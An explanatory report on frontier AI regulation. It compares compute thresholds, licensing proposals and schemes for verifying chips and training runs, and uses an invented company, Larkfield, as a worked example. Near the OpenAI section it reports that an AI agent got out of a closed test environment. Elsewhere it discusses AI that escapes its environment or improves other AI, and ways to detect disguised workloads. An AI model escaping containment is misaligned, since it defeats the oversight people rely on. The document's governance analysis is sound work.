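| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | None | 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
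| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. Larkfield's run would reach 10^24 FLOP on its third day, when Scher and colleagues would stop it, and Al Ramiah's limit after 29 days. Miotti and Aguirre would let it finish with a licence, since the same chips would need almost eight years to reach their ban threshold of 10^27 FLOP. However, Larkfield's data centre has a rated speed of 10^19 FLOP/s, which is exactly Miotti's speed limit and a tenth of Aguirre's.

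Scher and colleagues set the line this low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider a line that is too high much worse than one that is too low. They also expect models trained at 10^24 FLOP to be much more capable by the time any agreement takes effect. Had it been in force, their ban would have stopped the training of two well-known models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using models that already existed when the ban began.

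Their monitoring line, 10^22 FLOP, is within reach of a small laboratory. Sixteen H100 chips at 40 per cent of their rated speed perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so they need

10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.56 million seconds, or about 18 days.

The chips cost roughly $500,000 to buy in 2025. A laboratory that rented them at two dollars per chip-hour would pay about $14,000 for the run. Under this proposal, it would need approval and work under supervision. California's law would not apply to it even if it used ten thousand times as much computation.

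### How far a fixed line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, through better algorithms and better training data. If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, an ability that takes C₀ operations now will take

C(t) = C₀ ÷ g^t

after t years.

The newest broad estimate of g, from Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), is about 10, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. Most earlier estimates covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's guess also includes post-training, the further training that follows.

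At that rate, what takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^23 in two years. A developer could then match a model that the EU now presumes to pose a systemic risk while using only 10^23 FLOP, the level at which EU guidelines begin to call a model general-purpose. Larkfield could match the result of its 100-day run in one day. Sixteen H100 chips could perform 10^23 FLOP in six months.

The answer depends heavily on g, and estimates of g range from about 3 to 60. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a roughly threefold fall each year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimated a sixfold fall. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025)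 used models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated 16 or 60, depending on how it combined the trends. Its forecast for the following year was 20.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What replaces 10^25 FLOP after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, *Rosetta Stone* | 6 times | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10 times (range 2 to 50) | 10^23 (range 2.5 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^21) |
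| MIRI, December 2025 | 20 times (range 2 to 200) | 2.5 × 10^22 (range 2.5 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^20) |

MIRI's post measures how quickly later developers reach a level that others have already reached. This is the relevant measure for a fixed threshold because the concern is that later developers will build an equally dangerous model while staying below it. But the data are limited. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and some developers tune their models to do well on the tests researchers use to compare them. Ho says some of the trend lines rest on a handful of models and admits that the best guess of 10 could change from one day to the next.

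Small developers may also gain less from this progress than the averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the largest improvements, such as the move to the transformer design behind today's language models, save far more computation in large runs than in small ones. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress might reduce the computation needed by a factor of only 20, compared with the 22,000 that Ho's 2024 paper estimated in general. If this holds, home computers will become able to train dangerous models later than a simple projection suggests. However, the experiments did not measure gains from better data, and they went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so applying their results to today's models requires a long extrapolation.

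The largest training runs are also growing, by about five times a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that pace, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be a hundredth of the size of the largest run in just under three years. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, raised this objection in October 2026 to Anthropic's draft bill, which set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as predicting that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November, and EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP.

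A fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary companies while missing a growing number of capable small models. In 2025, the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted an EU official as saying that many models had probably passed the EU's threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier abilities with less computation. The threshold has to rise if the rule is meant to cover only the few leading companies of the day, and fall if the rule is meant to keep a particular danger, such as help with a biological weapon, from spreading. Legislators who want both need two thresholds, or a criterion besides compute.

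### What the count leaves out

Distillation lets a developer build a small model from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI's Ho, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and took about 3 per cent of the compute. At the same ratio, a distilled copy of the 3.6 × 10^25 model would take about 10^24 FLOP and fall below every threshold in force except the EU's lower one. The EU's guidelines partly address this by treating a smaller variant as general-purpose if the larger model behind it met the test, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This rule works when a company shrinks its own model, but it is harder to apply to a rival that collects answers through a public chatbot without disclosing it.

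Post-training can make a model more capable than one trained with more compute. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Outsiders can also add abilities to a model through fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

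The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that someone in the EU who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only after using more than a third of the original training compute, so most modifications do not trigger them. For the example model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while an ordinary fine-tuning run at 1 per cent would use 3.6 × 10^23. The rule helps small businesses, but it would also help a group that used little compute to remove a model's safeguards. Scher and colleagues would forbid the 1 per cent run, because their limit for post-training is 10^23 FLOP.

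The remaining gap is computation at the time of use, which engineers call inference. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and an operator can have a model attempt a task a hundred times and keep the best result. Neither practice adds to the training count. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold rules and found that all of them depend on training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. Two copies of the same weights can therefore have the same legal status even if one runs with a hundred times the computing power of the other.

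Limits on processing speed, like those Miotti and Aguirre propose, could help because they apply to chips whether they are training a model or running one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that if dangerous results require a great deal of inference, only large data centres could produce them, and a strict regime would already be monitoring those. A model that is dangerous even when run with little computing power is harder to control. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards.

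### The defence of compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, so they propose using a threshold only to identify models that deserve a closer look. Regulators would then use other evidence, above all tests of the model, to decide what its developer must do. Heim and Koessler consider compute the best available first filter because it is related to risk, easy to measure, hard to evade, knowable before training and verifiable by outsiders.

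This kind of filter also exempts most of the industry. Only a few companies can train frontier models, and each does so once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), so a high threshold leaves a regulator with few training runs to review. *Beyond Training*, which is critical of thresholds, also calls them a useful "pre-screen" but says they cannot govern what happens to a model after training.

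The computer scientist Sara Hooker, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is more critical. She calls the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and quickly changing, and considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The defence answers part of this criticism well, since the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold loses only some time and money on an assessment. It is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, such as MegaSyn, the drug-discovery program that found poisons, which would never be assessed under a filter based only on compute.

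The EU's law comes closest to the filter that Heim and Koessler describe, because it allows for errors in both directions. A provider above 10^25 can contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. California's SB 53 has neither option and classifies models as frontier models only if they are above 10^26, however weak they are. Its duties are fairly light, so its mistakes do less harm. The treaty drafts use the threshold to trigger a ban, which cannot be a first filter because there is no second stage at which an examiner could find the model harmless.

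### Other triggers

**Capability tests** measure what legislators care about. Article 51 includes one in principle, since a model also counts as a systemic risk if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, reveal high-impact capabilities. But someone has to choose the test and the pass mark, and the model has to exist before it can be tested, so a developer can't find out before a training run whether it will need approval. The result can also become outdated, since a model's abilities can grow after release. The treaty drafters consider the delay a decisive objection. Barnett argues that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, it may be impossible to prove to other states that every copy is gone, so a test that reveals the danger after training comes too late.

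**Company size** is easier to establish. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This addresses much of Sacks's complaint about small firms, because firms below that threshold avoid the heavier duties regardless of how many operations they use in training. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a new laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it has sold anything.

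A threshold based on spending avoids that problem. Michigan's House Bill 4668 sets no compute threshold and would apply to developers that spent at least $100 million over the previous year, including at least $5 million on one model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also used costs, with one threshold of about $100 million and another of $5 million for smaller models, the second aimed at distillation. At two dollars per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP on H100 chips. As chips become cheaper, the same sum buys more computation, so developers can use more computation before they reach a spending threshold, and the law doesn't cover firms merely because they use better hardware. A spending threshold doesn't adjust for better algorithms, however, and a model's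 cost is easier to dispute than the number of operations it took.

A regulator can also keep a list of named models or developers, as the Commission can under its power to designate models. The regulator can update the list within weeks of a surprise such as DeepSeek, without needing a new formula. But because it has discretion over the list, companies cannot be sure in advance whether they will be on it, and they have a strong incentive to lobby.

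No single trigger performs well on every criterion, so most drafters combine several. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that the underlying problem is one of fit, since most risks rise gradually, whereas a threshold divides developers sharply into those inside and outside it. Legislators have to compromise between what they want to regulate and what can be measured.

### Who may change the number

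Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and may add benchmarks and indicators. It does so by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend this arrangement as a model because it avoids a full legislative vote. At Ho's rate, however, the compute needed for a given ability still falls by a factor of about three during a six-month wait. In July 2026, the consolidated text of the Act still had the original figure of 10^25.

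California gives its officials less power. The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", with the first report due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. It must consider whether developers can tell early on if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute thresholds meet those criteria better than capability tests do. Elected legislators decide whether to act on the advice and so keep control of the law's scope, but a change could easily take more than a year.

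Scher and colleagues would allow changes during negotiations and after their agreement takes effect. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, with a technical body to coordinate the restrictions. They keep the council small because an agreement is easier to adjust when fewer governments have to consent. Every other member would be bound by limits set by two countries. The two would also have to agree with each other, and a lower threshold might hurt one of them more, for instance the one with weaker algorithms and more chips.

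Lowering the threshold also works only for a limited time. Scher and colleagues calculate that if the compute needed for training falls threefold each year, the size at which chip clusters must be monitored has to fall threefold too. Their limit of 16 H100 chips would drop to five after a year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. They therefore want to restrict research that makes training more efficient. So does Barnett, who thinks governments would need such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. The treaty would then have to define the forbidden research, which can't be done in FLOP.

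## Licensing and approval of developers and models

A compute threshold can determine which developers need a licence, but drafters still have to decide when those developers must apply, what they must prove, who judges the proof and how an authority can revoke a licence.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed treatment of licensing. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and did not all endorse every claim. The paper described licensing as the strictest way to enforce safety standards, above voluntary certification and fines, and as justified only for the riskiest AI. It said that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

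Later proposals are stricter. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, has turned the licensing plan in *A Narrow Path* into briefs for legislators. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes building part of the permission system into AI chips.

### When a developer has to apply

A licensing system could require Larkfield, the invented company with the 100-day training run, to get permission before it rents chips, starts training, lets its own staff use the model or releases it. Someone who modifies the model later could need permission too. Requiring a licence earlier can prevent more kinds of harm, but the authority then has less evidence on which to base its decision.

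ControlAI proposes three licences in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*:

- **Compute licence.** The operator of a data centre needs one above 10^17 FLOP/s, the rated speed of about 100 H100 chips. It must track its hardware and verify who its customers are.
- **Training licence.** Larkfield needs one before any run above 10^25 FLOP.
- **Application licence.** Companies that build products on a licensed model need one, and it also covers modifications. Approval is automatic if the model's capabilities do not rise significantly.

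The compute licence applies far below frontier scale. A data centre exactly at the limit, running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, would need almost eight years to perform 10^25 operations. Such a low limit makes it harder to split a training run among small sites, but many operators who will never host a training run would need a licence. In the American version of the brief, ControlAI argues that without the application licence, a company could build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use.

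Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence for wide deployment from a licence for development. A deployment licence resembles the approval of medicines, which companies can sell only after proper testing. They give three reasons why a deployment licence may not be enough. Someone could steal or leak a model before release. Developers also use models internally and test them with paid workers, which makes it hard to separate development from deployment. And some models may never go on sale, because their owner prefers to use them to invent other products.

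The paper cites two precedents for requiring approval before release. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate for testing and fly under special restrictions. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register, follow handling rules, undergo security assessments and accept inspections. The pathogen programme is the closer match for model weights, since the danger from both pathogens and weights starts with possession, whether or not they are sold.

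Aguirre's tiers depend on how autonomous, general and intelligent a system is. A system strong in only one of these needs no permission for training, one strong in two needs registration, and one strong in all three needs prior approval of a safety and security plan. He would forbid any system above his caps on computing power. Under these tiers a superb chess program needs no permission, but it would if the tiers were based on intelligence alone. However, Larkfield could not be sure before training which tier its model would fall into.

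### What the applicant has to show

Before a model is trained, an examiner can check the developer's precautions but can only estimate what the training run will produce. For a development licence, Anderljung and colleagues suggest requiring adequate protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new run. ControlAI asks for a detailed plan for reducing risks, including a procedure for shutting down a system that proves too dangerous. An examiner could check, for example, whether the developer has locked its server rooms and rehearsed a shutdown.

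A developer can test a model once it is fully or partly trained. Anderljung and colleagues want to establish which dangerous capabilities the model has or could acquire, and how reliably it does what its developer or user intends. Examiners would compare what people can do with the model to what they can already do without it, so instructions that anyone can find in a library would count for little. Outside experts would repeat the assessment, with enough access and time to do it properly. The findings would lead to one of four results.

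| Result of the assessment | Example in the paper | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new ideas | Limits on sharing the weights and close monitoring, for perhaps 12 months |
| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict pathogens that evade them | Customer checks, forbidden uses, limits on fine-tuning |
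| Severe risk that safeguards cannot contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release, and possibly deletion |

The developer would carry out a lighter version of the assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update. Outsiders can add abilities to a model after its release, so an approval that nobody revisits would gradually become outdated.

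ControlAI would tolerate much less uncertainty. It would forbid the development or deployment of any system without a "safety case", a robust argument for why the AI won't use its dangerous capabilities. An inconclusive assessment could lead to a monitored release under the 2023 proposal, but it would end the project under ControlAI's. The American brief misstates the rule, saying that nobody should develop a system "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which, read literally, permits only the systems that ControlAI wants to stop.

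ControlAI would prohibit some kinds of AI even with a licence or below the thresholds: AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI that can escape its designated environment and AI that improves or develops other AI. When the group announced *A Narrow Path* online, a reader objected that the last prohibition would be too unpopular to implement, or too weak to be useful. The authors replied that it applies only to "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation, and not to software that people write. Another reader pointed out that ChatGPT is such a system, because its weights come from optimisation. That seems right, so if Larkfield's engineers used a chatbot to write training code, they could be breaking the rule.

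*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, proposes a narrower restriction for the same danger, listing "speed limits" on self-improvement among five principles for legislation. One option is a waiting period during which a much more capable model may not help to improve its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model before using it for such research, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). An inspector could check whether a developer had waited far more easily than decide whether one AI has "improved" another, although a two-week wait only postpones the danger.

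### Who decides, and how a licence ends

Anderljung and colleagues leave open whether a new or an existing agency should decide. ControlAI's American brief would make the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, an independent regulator outside the Department of Commerce. The president would nominate its commissioners for staggered terms and the Senate would confirm them, with neither party holding more than half the seats plus one. Fees from AI companies could fund the agency, as drug companies' fees help fund the Food and Drug Administration. A separate board of experts would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a model or application. The regulator in the Sanders-Casar bill would have similar control over development and release.

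Some advocates of stronger oversight would keep testing separate from licensing. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making the British safety institute independent but says it should not become a regulator. A company may show government scientists less of its work if those scientists can also refuse it a licence. But a regulator without its own testers has to rely on those of another organisation.

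Even a temporary refusal can be expensive. If Larkfield has already rented its 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a 30-day wait costs $14.4 million. ControlAI's briefs set no deadline for a decision and do not mention appeals. In the United States, though, general administrative law would probably let a company challenge a refusal in court.

Withdrawing a licence is simple in principle. Anderljung and colleagues cite the precedent of financial regulators, who can revoke a bank's authorisation. They also want developers to be able to withdraw a released model at short notice. ControlAI would let the regulator remove licences, delete AI systems and pursue developers criminally for violating its prohibitions. AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, from a Cambridge research programme, says the state also needs people who can detect, investigate and prosecute unlicensed training, perhaps in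 the police or security services. Without them, a ban on unlicensed training would mainly constrain companies that apply for licences.

Under Aguirre's hardware controls, a chip would perform only a certain amount of training or inference before it needed new permission. An authority could therefore turn a model off by withholding permission, without relying on the company to obey a revocation. If each allowance were small, the licence would need almost continuous renewal. This would give whoever controls the permissions great power over every business that depends on the model, and it would not affect chips that lack the controls.

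Amodei's plan resembles a licence but may work differently when the authority does nothing. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or testers they license would then examine the models. The government could block releases, internal use and training that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", but it would have to follow a defined procedure. If an overworked agency fails to act, a developer that needs a licence has to wait, whereas a developer can go ahead if the agency only has the power to block.

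### OpenAI's proposal of November 2026

On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They gave human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI, one with the aims its makers intended, might be beyond control if people could no longer understand it (quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

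The post proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that developers be required to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

For measuring progress, OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

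perplexity = P^(−1/N),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to a whole passage and N is the number of tokens in it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as someone choosing among four equally likely ones. Lower scores are better. OpenAI calls the measure its "closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would be a poor basis for a legal limit without much more work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who proposed it, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies. One reason is that models divide text into tokens differently. If two models each assign a passage a probability of 2^(−100), but one divides it into 50 tokens and the other into 100, their perplexities are 4 and 2, although they predict the passage equally well. Using a common unit such as the character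 would fix this, but the companies would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data. Pachocki also concedes that perplexity does not measure what a model gains by reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them.

A perplexity score also does not show how far a model has surpassed people. Someone would have to decide which human abilities count and what score means a model exceeds them by too much. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post leaves that choice to society and does not state where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Faisal notes that the post also has no timetable and no role for government. OpenAI's post of May 2023,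 by contrast, proposed an international inspectorate. Altman still wants governments involved, however, and in September 2026 he asked the UN Security Council for shared standards.

In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism fits the first principle, which sets no numerical limit and can be relaxed. The second would become a licensing rule if a legislature named an examiner and a standard of proof. OpenAI also has a reason to want common rules, because a rule that binds every company would reduce the competitive disadvantage of stopping. The company reports that it halted work on its strongest models in September, when an AI agent got out of a closed test environment, and that it lost ground to competitors because of the delay.

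| Proposal | When permission applies | Evidence | Who decides | Refusal or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Wide release, possibly development | Risk assessment, outside scrutiny, security | An agency, not specified | No release; revocation |
| ControlAI | Large data centres, training, applications | Risk plan, shutdown procedure, safety case | National regulator and expert board | Loss of licence, deletion, prosecution |
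| Keep the Future Human | By tier, and again during use | Stricter for each tier | National authorities | Chips stop without new permission |
| Amodei | Training, internal use, release | Risk assessment and mandatory tests | Government, with licensed testers | Government may block |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Each new capability threshold | Proof of sufficient safeguards | Not named | Not named |

### Objections and replies

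The main argument for a licence is that fines come after the harm, and a large enough harm cannot be undone. A licence also gives the regulator information early. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, addressed to Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, Ritchie adds an economic argument that having one regulator for the underlying models could be less burdensome overall than regulating only their uses. If Larkfield's model has a dangerous fault, finding it once is cheaper than having every hospital and bank that bought the model find it separately.

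The most serious objection is that no test can yet show that a model is safe. Anderljung and colleagues conceded in 2023 that evaluations were at an early stage and needed to become more standardised, more objective and better at revealing dangerous abilities. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* still described frontier AI as "exposing the limits of today's testing systems". If a tester fails to get instructions for a weapon out of a model, someone more skilled may still succeed later.

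Imperfect tests can be good enough for a licence meant only to screen out the worst cases, and Anderljung's scheme allows for them with its middle categories and monitoring. They are not enough if developers must present a robust safety case, and if nobody can write one, the licensing requirement amounts to a ban. ControlAI would accept a ban on the most capable systems because it considers building them without such proof reckless. A legislator who wants development to continue under supervision should choose a different standard of proof and say openly that some dangerous models may pass.

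Regulators may also lack the expertise to judge the evidence. Companies know more about their models than officials do, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that this can lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Their remedies include independent advice, staff rotation and a waiting period before former regulators may work for the companies. Fees from developers would help an agency compete for engineers, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts only five to ten frontier developers in the United States. An agency funded by so few companies could lose a noticeable part of its budget if one left the market, so it would have a motive to keep them all content.

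The small number of firms also strengthens the complaint that licences protect incumbents. An application costing $5 million, for example, would add about 10 per cent to the $48 million cost of Larkfield's run, but only half a per cent to a run costing $1 billion. Anderljung and colleagues propose subsidies for smaller developers and requirements that do not overburden newcomers. Subsidies can cover the fee and the paperwork but do less about delay, which hurts a firm with one product more than a firm with ten. A deadline for decisions would probably help small developers at least as much as subsidies.

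Licensing is also hard to enforce on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. An authority can refuse permission before release, but revoking it afterwards doesn't remove the copies people already have. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest that developers keep the weights private until publishing them appears sufficiently safe. This preserves the power to withdraw a model but sacrifices outside research and cheap local use. It also doesn't address weights that a foreign company publishes without a licence. ControlAI's application licence covers products built on licensed models, so the status of those foreign models is unclear. Aguirre's metered chips could in principle stop these models, but only if people ran them on such chips.

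Licensing only the release of models would also miss internal use, which is why Amodei wants the government to have power over internal deployment and ControlAI starts with training. But licensing training brings back the problem of evidence, because the authority has to approve the run based on the company's plans. A sensible compromise would be for the authority to approve the plans before training and the model before staff may use it widely. Larkfield would then need two approvals, and the authority would need access to its offices as well as its products.

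The Carnegie Endowment prefers supervising the whole company to regulating each model. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes supervisors who stay in regular contact with a developer and learn how it works. They could offer informal advice, require changes to business practices or delay a launch. Supervision can complement a licence or replace it, and it addresses the complaint about regulators' expertise better than occasional licence applications do. But it gives officials wide discretion, and a company that disagrees with them may find it hard to identify a rule the officials have broken. California and the EU have so far relied mainly on duties to assess risks and report incidents, which *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises for laboratory staff.

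## Monitoring chips, data centres and training runs

A licence or a limit on computing power is hard to enforce if nobody can tell what a company's chips are doing. At present regulators mostly rely on what companies report. Samar Ansari found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither the EU, the United States nor the UK has an independent technical means of checking the training compute that developers report. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, warns that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside oversight.

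Koopmanschap and Barten, following Scher and colleagues, divide verification into three tasks. Inspectors have to ensure that declared facilities follow the rules, bring every new chip under monitoring, and find undeclared capacity.

| Task | What inspectors measure | Where the evidence comes from | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep declared facilities within the rules | Chip activity, power use, network traffic, training records | Inspectors on site, the operator, devices in or near the chips | Consent of the host state and the operator |
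| Bring new chips under monitoring | Chips made, sold and installed | Chip factories, sellers, data-centre owners | A few firms and the states where they work |
| Find undeclared capacity | Buildings, cooling equipment, electricity use, sales records | Satellites, aircraft, power companies, informants | None for satellites; airspace for aircraft; power companies for their records |

The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus mostly on declared facilities. For example, seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include inspections of chip factories.

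### Checking a declared training run

Koopmanschap and Barten start from a strict arrangement based on the work of Scher and colleagues. Owners would move every covered chip into a monitored facility, where inspectors would have continuous access, backed by tamper-proof cameras and meters on the power supply and network. If the inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would switch those chips off and the inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be technically sufficient because an operator can, as a last resort, cut the power to a whole building from one point. That is probably right, but cutting the power would also cut off the data centre's customers, so governments would want a way to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

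Suppose inspectors want to confirm that Larkfield spent its 100 days training the model it declared. They can begin by comparing the operations its declared jobs needed with the 3.5 × 10^25 its chips could perform. Power meters give a separate estimate of how hard the chips worked. A 5 per cent error in that estimate would leave 1.7 × 10^24 operations in doubt. That amount hardly matters under California's threshold of 10^26, but it is more than Scher and colleagues would allow for an entire training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

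Software can also recognise AI training from the outside by its pattern of power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that did so with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Those results came from cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator trying to disguise its workloads.

Repeating part of the training is a much stronger check. Under a scheme that the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, the chips save copies of the model's weights at intervals, and the inspectors receive a hash of each copy. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, but nobody can work out the file from the string. After the run, the inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and see whether they arrive at the same weights.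 If a fraction f of the intervals is false and the inspectors check k of them, their chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 5 per cent of the intervals are false and 60 are checked at random, the chance of finding at least one false interval is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. If Larkfield's run had 1,000 intervals, repeating 60 of them would take 6 per cent of the original computation, or six days on the same chips.

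The formula assumes that repeating a false interval always exposes it. Nobody has proved that for the existing methods, and Baker and colleagues list the detection of faked training records among the open research problems. Even a perfect match would show only that Larkfield trained the model it declared. Examiners would still have to test whether the model was dangerous, and legislators would have to decide whether the training rule was sensible.

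### Following new chips from the factory

Advanced chipmaking is unusually easy to monitor because so few firms can do it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors track each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility. Production would stop at any factory whose output inspectors could not track.

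The main tool is a registry, which seven of the eight proposals include. Each chip has an identity number, the factory reports what it made, and each later owner reports what arrived. If the factories report 100,000 chips and the data centres register 97,000, someone has to explain what happened to the other 3,000. Together, those 3,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 96 days.

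A registry records where a chip is supposed to be. To check where it really is, an inspector can visit, or a server can send the chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds to come back, the chip is at most

d = c × t ÷ 2

away, where c is about 300,000 kilometres per second. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply settles nothing, because ordinary network delays also take time. One estimate that Ansari cites puts the cost of a worldwide system at less than $1 million over several years, with a few dozen servers.

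The US Congress is considering a law along these lines. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025 to stop controlled chips from reaching China. The draft would allow checks through facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. In November 2026, the bill was one of three on chip security that senators might add to the annual defence bill.

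The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, calls the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

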